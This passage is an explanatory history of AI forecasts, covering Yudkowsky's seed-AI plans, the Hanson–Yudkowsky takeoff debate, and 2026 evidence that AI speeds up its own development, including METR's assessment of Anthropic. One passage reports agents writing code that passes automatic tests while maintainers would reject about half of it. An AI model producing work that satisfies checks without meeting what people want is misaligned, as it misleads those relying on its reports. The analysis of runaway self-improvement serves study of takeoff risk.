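It is less clear when the Institute gave up on the dates. Yudkowsky changed his mind about several things between 2000 and 2003. He realised that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, which weakened the case for speed. In the Plan he had written that humanity was in no position to be picky about what kind of Singularity it got. But if a carelessly built AI could be as deadly as a war fought with nanotechnology, building one before such a war broke out would not protect humanity.

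He also lost confidence in his forecasting. In a May 2006 post headed "Anti-singularity spam", Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that he had learned only in 2003 about research on heuristics and biases (the mental shortcuts people use to judge probabilities, and the errors that result), and "had to throw out all my futurism from previous years and start over". The post is mostly about the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a detailed story more probable than a simpler one it contains. He used it to criticise Kurzweil, whose book he thought included far too many details for all of them to be true.

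The criticism applies at least as well to the Plan. If five essential stages each have an independent 80 percent chance of finishing on time, the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or 33 percent. Yudkowsky had reduced this problem somewhat by marking some stages as optional and preparing fallbacks, but meeting the target still required many successes in a row.

Yudkowsky still believed that a very small team could succeed. In April 2003 he told a mailing list that the Institute needed "extremely bright programmers", and that he hoped to attract them with a book about rational thinking. The book became a long series of blog posts instead. *So You Want to be a Seed AI Programmer*, which Garfinkel quotes as evidence of Yudkowsky's views in 2005 or earlier, describes the people he wanted. It says that a new theory, the successor to the one in *Levels of Organization*, would save time and might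 allow the project to manage with fewer people, as long as they were brilliant. It adds that some people who had understood the older theory at the first attempt still lacked the ability to work on the AI. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky was still arguing that a small team with little computing power could succeed.

The Institute eventually supported some AI programming. In 2007 it made the AI researcher Ben Goertzel its director of research, and in 2008 it gave a grant to OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI, based largely on code donated by Goertzel's company, Novamente. Google paid eleven interns to work on OpenCog that summer. The Institute later lost interest in the project, and it had not built a seed AI when Goertzel stepped down in 2010.

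In its tax filings, the Institute stated its purpose from 2000 to 2006 as creating "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". From 2010, its stated purpose was to develop the theory of such an AI, support research and improve humanity's chances of surviving future technology. In 2009 it also launched The Uncertain Future, a website where visitors could work out their own forecasts.

The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) gives no date for an AI and no plan to build one. Its priorities are to publish research on making AI beneficial, raise money, improve the organisation and run its annual conference, the Singularity Summit. The Institute would hire two more full-time researchers if its income grew by $500,000 a year. The plan's research list includes estimating when general AI might arrive.

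On his website, Yudkowsky now disowns everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier as "completely obsolete", which covers the Plan and all the dates in the table. He no longer considers the theory in *Levels of Organization* useful for building an AI from scratch, but still thinks it is a decent hypothesis about how human intelligence evolved.

### Garfinkel's criticism and the replies

In 2022 Yudkowsky said publicly that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, responded by reviewing Yudkowsky's earlier forecasts. He argued that people should take Yudkowsky's arguments seriously but not defer to his risk estimates more than to those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI for a long time.

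Garfinkel gave two examples he considered fairly clear-cut. One was the prediction that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and cause human extinction by default. The other was the Institute's 2001 guess that its AI would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". He thought they showed a tendency to hold dramatic views with too much confidence. He acknowledged that he had deliberately picked bad predictions and that a complete survey would make a better impression.

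Yudkowsky's defenders pointed to his youth. He was 20 when he published the Plan and 21 at the start of 2001. One defender compared the criticism to digging up somebody's old school essays. Garfinkel thought 20 was not so young, especially for someone who had already studied the subject for years. Another commenter made the more important point that disowning a prediction doesn't remove it from a person's record. His age is a good reason to give these forecasts little weight when judging what he thinks now, but it doesn't affect whether they came true.

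Yudkowsky has made a related defence. He wrote that almost nobody in 1999 was attaching probability distributions to forecasts, so it was anachronistic to blame his younger self for not doing so. This is not quite right, because *The Plan to Singularity* does give 95 and 65 percent ranges for nanotechnology, although they were too narrow.

The defenders also noted that the Institute had called its dates "only a guess" and had said they depended heavily on funding. One defender read the range of 2005 to 2020 as about 70 percent confidence. Under the Brier score, the penalty for a miss is 0.49 at 70 percent confidence and 0.81 at 90 percent, so the forecast looks much less reckless if this reading is right.

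A lack of funding partly explains the failure too. In 2001 Yudkowsky wrote that he would have a reasonable chance of reaching the Singularity by 2005 if someone gave him $100 million a year. The Institute had far less than that. The investor Peter Thiel agreed to match $100,000 of donations in a successful fundraiser that ended in February 2006. But money doesn't fully explain the failure, because Yudkowsky had also said that he knew how to build a seed AI on a cluster of ordinary computers, which would have cost far less.

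The 2010 date was a target and not a prediction in January 2000, when he said outright that it was not the most likely date and estimated that AI would arrive in 2020 without extra effort. It is therefore fair to record only that the project missed its target.

The defence does not work for Yudkowsky's January 2001 e-mail to Fehlinger, in which he wrote that 2025 now seemed "ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity" and that Fehlinger could rely on its having happened by then. He did not make this prediction conditional on the Institute's funding, or even on its success. If "ridiculously far beyond" meant at least a 95 percent chance that the Singularity would come by the end of 2025, the failed prediction scores at least 0.90.

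He also once explained that he had arrived at the range of 2005 to 2020 by starting with his real guess, about 2008 to 2015, and widening it at both ends until an earlier or later Singularity seemed unlikely. The range was therefore a forecast rather than a deadline, and his method suggests that he was more than 70 percent confident in it.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected to Garfinkel's whole approach. He argued that Yudkowsky was one of the first to see that AI would matter, that anyone who does pioneering work will make mistakes, and that Yudkowsky's ideas deserve more attention than his exact probabilities. That may be a good reason to read him, but the target of 2010, the range ending in 2020 and the assurance about 2025 all missed.

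The later dates were not absurdly far off, however. There is a good case that in December 2026, six years after the Institute's range ended, AI exceeds human intelligence on a loose reading of Vinge's definition. A prediction in 2001 that such machines were a century away would have been much further off. Yudkowsky was more seriously wrong about how they would be built. He expected a few brilliant programmers to write a mind on a small cluster of computers, but the AI of 2026 learned most of its abilities from enormous amounts of data, in data centres that cost billions of dollars.

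## How AI came to take part in its own improvement by 2026

The Singularity Institute never built its seed AI, but by 2026 AI systems were doing much of the work of developing their successors. Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson had argued years earlier about how this would happen. Yudkowsky expected a sudden takeoff in one place, while Hanson expected machines to improve more gradually through the work of many contributors.

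### The debate of 2008 and 2011

Hanson opened the exchange in November 2008 with a thought experiment, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). An imaginary company called UberTool has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to spend millions improving them in private, use the better tools to improve the set again, and emerge only when it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

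Hanson's real-life comparison was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. The tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

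Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop had been too weak. He focused on how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. A better text editor helps a programmer a little without changing the programmer's brain, but an AI that redesigned itself would improve the system doing the design work.

The two men debated in person on 29 June 2011 at Jane Street, a trading firm. Yudkowsky described the scenario he usually imagined as "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he had borrowed. In this scenario, a small team finds some deep insights, combines them with published ones and works in its basement until it has an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. He guessed that the field still needed about ten major insights. People often misdate this passage to 2008.

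His main evidence was the difference between chimpanzees and people. The two lineages separated about five million years ago, which he thought was too recent for evolution to have built much new machinery in the brain. Yet only people do science, so a small change in design can have enormous effects. He also pointed out that a machine that did what a brain does, but a million times faster, would do a year's thinking in about 31 seconds.

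Hanson thought that a mind's power comes mostly from its content, the many facts, routines and strategies it has accumulated. He compared a mind to New York. Somebody could build a better-planned city in the desert, but few people would move there, because a city is valuable mainly for what is already in it. An AI in a basement would start with almost nothing and have to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought it had a small chance of succeeding, but that somebody should work on the possibility.

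Hanson thought intelligent machines might well make the world economy grow much faster, but with many firms sharing improvements. The places where the Industrial Revolution began had gained an advantage without taking over the world, because they needed trading partners and other places could copy them. He did allow for one sudden route, scanning a human brain and running a copy of it on a computer. The copy would be useless until it was accurate, and then it would work as well as a person. If computing was cheap by then, its makers could run a great many copies.

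Rapid progress alone therefore cannot settle the debate. Yudkowsky expected one project to cross a threshold and leave everyone else behind with little warning, while Hanson expected improvements to spread among competitors, so that none would get very far ahead.

### How AI helps to build AI

AI contributes most widely through programming. gentic.news reported that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code merged into, or added to, Anthropic's shared programs. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, because engineers now mostly direct and review Claude's work instead of typing code themselves. It adds that the increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

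Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated how much the extra code is worth. Kwa (2026) used a standard economic formula in which a researcher's output is code^β × other work^(1 − β), where β is the share of time the researcher used to spend coding. If β is one half and other work is unchanged, eight times the code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times the output. But AI may use more lines to do the same job, very roughly 1.83 times as many, based on an earlier METR experiment. In that case, useful code has grown only 4.4-fold and output about 2.1-fold. Kwa's central estimate was 2.5-fold, though some colleagues disagreed with the analysis.

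Other systems search for better algorithms. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, a language model proposes changes to a program and an automatic test scores each version. The model then proposes further changes to the best versions. AlphaEvolve sped up an important calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models by 23 percent, which cut their training time by 1 percent. It also found a scheduling rule that recovered 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity worldwide, and a simpler version of a circuit for one of the company's AI chips.

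AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so it was improving its own successors, but the feedback was weak. If a 1 percent saving let Google run 1 percent more searches, and these were as productive as the earlier ones, the extra searches would save only another hundredth of 1 percent. In Yudkowsky's comparison with a chain reaction, k would be 0.01.

AI agents, which carry out many steps of a job without supervision, also run experiments. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left an agent running for about two days to improve the training program of a small language model. He had chosen the problem and the measure of success. The agent tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the time needed to train a model to a fixed standard from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

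Agents are less reliable when an automatic test misses part of what people want. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 study of code that recent agents wrote to fix problems in real software. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests.

None of these systems rewrites itself the way Yudkowsky's seed AI was supposed to. A language model's abilities depend on billions of numbers that training sets automatically, and neither the model nor its developers can read and rewrite those numbers as they would a program. Instead, Claude helps write the code and run the experiments used to train a later Claude, and the improvement comes when that later model is finished.

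### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, provides the most detailed outside evidence on how much AI helps with its own improvement. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

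The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. From October 2025, the score rose at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. On that estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7 times the old rate.

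Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

Anthropic's public estimates had been lower. In April 2026 it wrote that AI was "well short" of doubling the pace of its progress. In August it said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the August document gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public statement was therefore consistent with the central estimate, but it gave readers the impression of a larger gap.

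METR's estimate of AI's share is more doubtful than its estimate of the overall pace. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. When researchers work faster, their company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments, and that computing power also speeds up progress.

In Tadepalli's formula, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. To double the pace with the same computers, AI would have to multiply the researchers' labour by 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5. If computing power also doubled, AI would only have to double the labour. The public therefore can't tell how much the AI contributed without knowing how much experimental computing Anthropic added.

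A blogger offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of notes. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Nobody credited AI agents with that jump, because agents were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models made no such jump in 2024 but made a similar one in late 2025, so Anthropic may have benefited from the same training method a year later.

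This is hard to rule out from public data. METR accepts that other causes probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but believes that AI is now the main one. Its reasons are redacted. The speedup in Anthropic's benchmark progress is well established, but the claim that AI caused most of it depends on evidence that few people have seen.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR also measures AI progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model succeeds at half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported on 20 November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable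 answers.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. People's times on the same task vary widely, and some tasks have only an estimated time because no person finished them. When *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. However, a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

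A model with a long time horizon on checkable tasks can't necessarily take over a researcher's job. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results resemble Epoch AI's finding that models have trouble judging the quality of work. Training a model to choose a promising research direction is especially hard because the outcome may not be clear for months.

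The writer Ramez Naam thinks benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data OpenAI and Google have published about their own research work. At a success rate of 80 percent, the benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A benchmark horizon of ten hours would correspond to about 18 minutes by OpenAI's internal figure. Real research involves unclear goals and half-documented code, so a gap is unsurprising. But AI can still save a lot of time on short tasks if there are enough of them.

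### Why faster research is not yet a runaway

Self-improvement becomes a runaway process only if each gain in research speed outweighs the extra work needed for the next gain. Suppose that AI does all the research and takes 12 months to double its own research speed. If each doubling requires 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months, because the AI is now twice as fast, and the third takes 6.75. In this idealised model, infinitely many doublings would take 48 months in total. If each doubling instead requires three times as much work as the last, the AI keeps improving, but the doublings take longer and longer, at 12 months, then 18, then 27.

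The need for experiments makes runaway improvement harder. Under Tadepalli's formula, doubling the labour without adding computers makes research 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast. If the previous doubling took 12 months, one that requires 1.5 times as much work then takes 12.3 months instead of 9, so progress slows slightly instead of accelerating. Adding computers could restore the acceleration, but somebody has to build and power them.

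Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks AI must already be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. AI capabilities grow through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If each used to supply half the growth and the computing power still grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total.
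2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and experimental computing has not sped up, tripling the pace requires 3², or nine times, as much labour.
3. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so maintaining the new pace for several months requires more labour still, perhaps ten times the original amount.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain. These reports are weak support, because people are poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 METR experiment, programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. Her estimate also depends on computing power for experiments growing at its old rate, which Tadepalli disputes.

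Even a tenfold gain would not establish that the loop can sustain itself. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions, breaks the loop into steps. Better models supply more research labour, which increases total research effort, which produces better models. He thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that better models supply a lot of labour, but much weaker evidence that more labour will keep increasing total effort, because a shortage of computing power could later become a serious obstacle. He now expects AI to take over AI research sooner than he had thought, but considers runaway improvement afterwards only moderately more likely than before.

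Davidson also points out that sceptics about AI's role need another explanation for the faster progress. If Anthropic's acceleration came from a better training method, then research effort has been producing more progress than people expected. That would also make a future feedback loop stronger once AI supplies the effort.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding too. The finding does not establish that k is above 1. Anthropic's staff still choose the research directions and its computing supply is still growing, so nobody has observed the loop running on AI labour alone.

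### What Anthropic and the forecasters expect

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration in progress caused by AI. Cotra explains that the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet this threshold. On 10 November it said in an amended securities filing that it had done so, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

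Others thought Anthropic might have crossed the threshold earlier. Cotra judged from METR's assessment that it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July already met the threshold, though it agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. The disagreement may be partly about how much of the acceleration to credit to AI. By METR's central figures, the overall pace has nearly doubled, but AI alone has increased it by a factor of only about 1.7.

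The boldest predictions are for 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive that year unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The forecaster among them who expected the fastest progress had previously given this a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. Cotra writes that a simple extrapolation, with the acceleration compounding, implies superintelligence within a year.

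These forecasters had reason to change their minds. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But a date that moves so far because of one assessment depends heavily on that assessment being right. The public part of the assessment is consistent with anything from a slight acceleration to nearly a tripling.

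### Seed AI compared with the AI of 2026

| | Yudkowsky's seed AI | Hanson's alternative | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds it | A small team with a few deep insights | Many firms and users who share improvements | A few large companies, drawing on published research |
| Computing needed | A cluster of ordinary computers | No fixed amount, since content matters more | Large data centres |
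| What it improves | Its own source code | Tools that other people also use and improve | The code, experiments and training of its successors |
| How fast the gains come | A sudden takeoff | Faster growth across the whole economy | About twice the old pace at one company |
| How visible it is | Hidden until late | Visible throughout industry | Public models and benchmarks, but much secret evidence |

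The forecast that a small team would build a seed AI was wrong. Nobody had built one by the 2010 target or by 2020, the end of the Institute's later range, and nobody has since. Instead, AI does a large share of the work on its successors, while people set the goals, pay for the computers and decide which results to use.

The two differ most in computing power. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates have typically been too high. But even 10^25 operations would have taken a cluster of 100 good computers from 2001 about three million years.

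Kaplan also writes that better algorithms have done more than anything else to improve AI's abilities in recent years. This partly supports Yudkowsky, who thought that insight mattered more than hardware. But Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because researchers find better algorithms by running many experiments, which require computing power that Yudkowsky did not plan for.

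Outsiders can see only part of this process. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. These measurements would tell the public far more than it would know about an AI built in a basement. But the companies' most capable models are often unreleased, and Anthropic's redactions show how little outsiders might learn if a much larger acceleration began.

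### What each side can claim

The evidence on how AI reached this point mostly favours Hanson. Language models got their knowledge from text written by a vast number of people, which is the accumulated content he thought a machine would need. The improvements came from many organisations, and the lead has changed hands. OpenAI pulled ahead in 2024, and Anthropic caught up after its own progress accelerated. AI's role in improving AI has also started to matter before any machine could do the work alone. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

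But Hanson was wrong about how the content would get into the machines. In 2011 he thought scanning human brains was the most likely way. Yudkowsky described an AI that would quickly absorb a lot of information from the Internet, which is close to what happened, but he expected the AI to be intelligent before it started reading. Language models became capable largely by reading. A general learning method turned out to be extremely powerful, and one design, the transformer, now handles subjects from law to chemistry, which is more than Hanson's comparison with a badly planned city would suggest.

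Secrecy also gives Yudkowsky's view some support. In 2008 Hanson listed information leaks among the conditions that keep competitors close together. Anthropic now withholds research findings to avoid helping rivals. If companies keep their best methods and strongest models to themselves while AI speeds up their work, a small lead could grow into a large one.

Hanson could answer that the leading companies buy chips from a worldwide industry, hire from one another and earn money from millions of customers, unlike a project isolated in a basement. A doubling of one company's pace over a year is also well within what he was willing to expect. He would probably add that the models' weakness at judgement shows how much useful content they still lack.

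Yudkowsky could answer that the important threshold is still ahead. On his account, human ancestors changed gradually for millions of years before they could do science, and then changed the world very quickly. AI's self-improvement is limited by human speed while people still have to choose the experiments and judge the results, so progress now may be a poor guide to progress once AI can do that work alone. This is a reasonable defence of a sudden takeoff, and nothing observed by December 2026 refutes it. It doesn't defend the idea that a small team could start one, because the projects closest to automating AI research are among the most expensive in the world.

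## Dates given by other AI researchers between 1997 and 2010

Between 1997 and 2010, several other researchers predicted when human-level or superhuman AI would arrive. Their forecasts got less attention than Kurzweil's or Yudkowsky's, but by 2009 some of these researchers were giving probabilities, which makes their forecasts easier to score fairly.

### Nick Bostrom's first third of the century

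Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, finished the first version of *How Long Before Superintelligence?* in December 1997. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes the cleverest people at nearly everything, including original science, wisdom and social skills. Reaching that level is a more demanding milestone than the one in Vinge's 1993 essay.

Bostrom took Moravec's 10^14 operations per second as his lower estimate of the computing power needed to match a brain. For his upper estimate, he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, and rounded the result to 10^17. The fastest supercomputer of the day performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, about six doublings short of the lower estimate and sixteen short of the upper one. Allowing 12 to 18 months per doubling, he expected supercomputers to reach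 the lower estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. He thought AI researchers might have to wait another ten years for machines of their own.

These hardware dates were right. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed 10^14 by 2005, as Bostrom noted in a postscript that October, and the American supercomputer Summit passed 10^17 in 2018.

He based his estimate for the software on neuroscience. He thought scientists would know enough about the brain's basic principles in about fifteen years, or by 2012, but called this "a wild guess". His main reason was that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, seems to be a flexible, general-purpose learner. When researchers rerouted visual signals into the hearing region of newborn ferrets' brains, that region became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille.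 If a few learning rules produce most of the brain's abilities, scientists have less to discover. But this argument, like Kurzweil's from the size of the genome, doesn't show how long the discovery will take.

Bostrom was right that a general learning method could achieve a great deal, but he doubted backpropagation, the method that succeeded. It trains a neural network by working out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusting that connection. He thought it scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons. It also needs a correct answer to compare with each output, and he could not see where those answers would come from outside specialised tasks. Developers still use backpropagation to train the leading AI systems of 2026. Ordinary text supplies the answers, because a language model learns by predicting the next word, which is already in the text.

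People often cite Bostrom's 1997 paper as a prediction of superintelligence by 2033. In a postscript of March 2008, Bostrom explained that he had meant only to outline the case for that belief, and that he put the probability at less than 50 percent. He had already written in 1997 that he would "outline the case", so he probably never meant it as a firm prediction. The date remains open until the end of 2033. If no superintelligence exists by then, that will slightly support his estimate.

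### Jürgen Schmidhuber's shrinking intervals

Bostrom thought Moore's law was a poor guide more than about fifteen years ahead. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist who worked on neural networks in Lugano, Switzerland, looked for a pattern in the past 40,000 years of history. In 2006 he pointed out that many of the most important events seem to fall about 80 × 2^n years before 2040, where 80 years is a human lifetime and n is a whole number.

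With n at 9, the formula gives a date about 41,000 years before 2040, when modern humans were spreading across the world. With n at 7, the date falls at the beginnings of agriculture, and with n at 6, at the first civilisations. The last few dates are 1720, 1880 and 1960, which he matched with the Enlightenment, the second industrial revolution and the early computer age. Each interval is half as long as the one before, so the dates converge on 2040, which he called Omega.

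The weakness of this method is that history contains a great many important events, and whoever makes the list can choose the ones that fit. The same formula works well for 1800:

| Years before 1800 | Approximate date | Event near that date |
|---|---|---|
| 10,240 | 8440 BC | Early farming in the Middle East |
| 5,120 | 3320 BC | Invention of writing |
| 2,560 | 760 BC | Greek alphabet |
| 1,280 | AD 520 | Fall of the western Roman Empire |
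| 640 | 1160 | First European universities |
| 320 | 1480 | Spread of printing in Europe |
| 160 | 1640 | Scientific revolution |
| 80 | 1720 | First practical steam engines |

Someone living in 1800, when factories were going up all over northern England, could have found this list very convincing. Such a list is also easy to make. If a date may be off by up to a tenth of its distance from the end point in either direction, the entry for 640 years earlier can be any event in a 128-year stretch of the Middle Ages.

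Schmidhuber raised a version of this objection himself. He suggested that history may always seem to speed up towards the present because people give the last few decades as much room in their memories and history books as much longer periods further back. His date has not passed, but nobody can tell from the pattern what has to happen in 2040, so the forecast is almost impossible to score.

### Ben Goertzel's ten years

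Ben Goertzel, later the Singularity Institute's director of research, gave a talk in 2006 called "Ten years to the Singularity if we really try". According to *Anticipating the singularity* (Wood, 2008), he gave an updated version a year later, with nine years and an extra "really". The New Atlantis (2009), reporting from the audience at the 2009 Singularity Summit, wrote that he said he had seven years left. All three talks point to 2016.

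Goertzel ran Novamente, a small software company. He wanted to combine several approaches to AI in one system and let it learn inside online virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users control characters. An AI could have a body there without anyone building a robot. The title of his 2009 talk lists virtual pets, robot children and artificial bioscientists, which suggests the progression he had in mind.

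The condition in the title would have been expensive to meet. Futurismic's *The AI Manhattan Project* (2007) reports his claim that a Manhattan Project-scale effort could produce general AI in less than a decade, and adds that he probably had a vested interest in saying so. The original project cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or more than $20 billion in 2007 money, and Novamente never had anything close to that.

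By the end of 2016, OpenCog, the successor to Novamente, was still a set of tools for researchers. Goertzel became chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, whose humanlike robot Sophia appeared that year and relied heavily on scripted conversation. He then founded SingularityNET, an online marketplace for AI services. OpenCog's developers have since worked on a new version called Hyperon, but the strongest AI systems of December 2026 are large neural networks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

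Whether Goertzel's forecast missed depends on how one treats its condition. People normally cancel a conditional bet when its condition fails. By that rule the forecast cannot be scored, because he never got a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He also gets no credit for it, because a forecast that could not have been wrong under the conditions that occurred is very weak evidence of skill.

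Goertzel's countdown weakens this defence. A job that needs ten years of serious effort still needs ten years if nobody has started it. Yet he cut his estimate from ten years to nine and then seven, as if the effort had begun in 2006 or the date did not really depend on it. If 2016 is read as a calendar date, the prediction was wrong.

Other companies' spending on AI chips has since more than met his condition. If the serious effort is counted from 2023, ten years would end in 2033, so he may still be roughly right about how long it takes. That would not be evidence for Novamente's design, because the money went to a different one.

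### The survey at the AGI-09 conference

Goertzel also co-wrote *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), which reports a survey of 21 people who attended a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence in Washington DC. Eleven were academics, including six doctoral students. Most of the others led or carried out research at companies and independent organisations, and the rest included an administrator and a patent attorney. All but four of the 21 said they were actively doing AI research.

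The survey asked about four milestones: passing the Turing test, solving problems as well as a third grader (aged eight or nine), doing Nobel-quality science, and exceeding human intelligence. For the Turing test, each person gave the years by which the chance of success would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The median answers were 2020, 2040 and 2075, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014).

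The respondents did not agree on the order of the milestones. A blog post about the results, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), called it odd that 42 percent expected a machine to pass the Turing test in ten to twenty years, while only 38 percent expected one to match a third-grader in that time. With 21 respondents, the difference is about one person, so it means nothing by itself. But it is plausible that the Turing test would come first, because a machine can imitate conversation without having a child's understanding of the physical world. Language models later passed short Turing tests while robots still struggled to tidy a room.

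Respondents also estimated how the dates would change if AI research received $100 billion, though a typing error changed the figure to $1 billion for some of them. Their dates moved by only a few years. If they were right, a lack of money explains little of why 2016 passed without Goertzel's singularity. But they may well have been wrong, since the AI of 2026 depends on data centres that cost billions of dollars. Few people in 2009 were planning to spend money that way, and respondents had to imagine for themselves how it might be used.

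AI Impacts' page on the survey warns that people who attend such a conference are probably unusually optimistic about when human-level AI will arrive. But they were not optimistic enough about the Turing test, the one milestone that can be partly checked. A straight line between their median dates for a 10 and a 50 percent chance gives about a 20 percent chance by 2025, the year experimenters first reported that a language model had passed the standard five-minute test. Some respondents may have had a much harder test in mind, and whether a machine has passed is still an open question under the terms of Kurzweil's bet.

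### Shane Legg's probability distribution

Shane Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel, gave the most exact forecast in this group. He was then a researcher at University College London, and in 2010 he co-founded the AI company DeepMind, which Google later bought. Legg (2009) reviewed his predictions at the end of the year in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. For ten years he had expected roughly human-level AI in 2025, and now he tried to work out how sure he was.

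| When he gave it | Forecast for human-level AI |
|---|---|
| About 1999 to 2009 | 2025 |
| End of 2009 | Most likely year 2025, mean 2028, 90 percent chance of a date between 2018 and 2036 |
| 2011 | 10 percent by 2018, 50 percent by 2028, 90 percent by 2050 |
| 2023 | Unchanged |
| About the end of 2025 | 50 percent by 2028 for "minimal AGI", with full AGI three to six years after it arrives |

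Legg started from computing power, as Moravec and Kurzweil had, but thought it would soon stop being the obstacle. He expected the fastest supercomputer to reach about 10^18 operations per second by 2020. The fastest machine that year reached a little under half that speed, and another passed 10^18 in 2022. Legg saw finding the right algorithms as the remaining problem and thought the brain offered useful hints. Neuroscientists had found good evidence that the brain learns from reward in much the same way as some existing computer programs.

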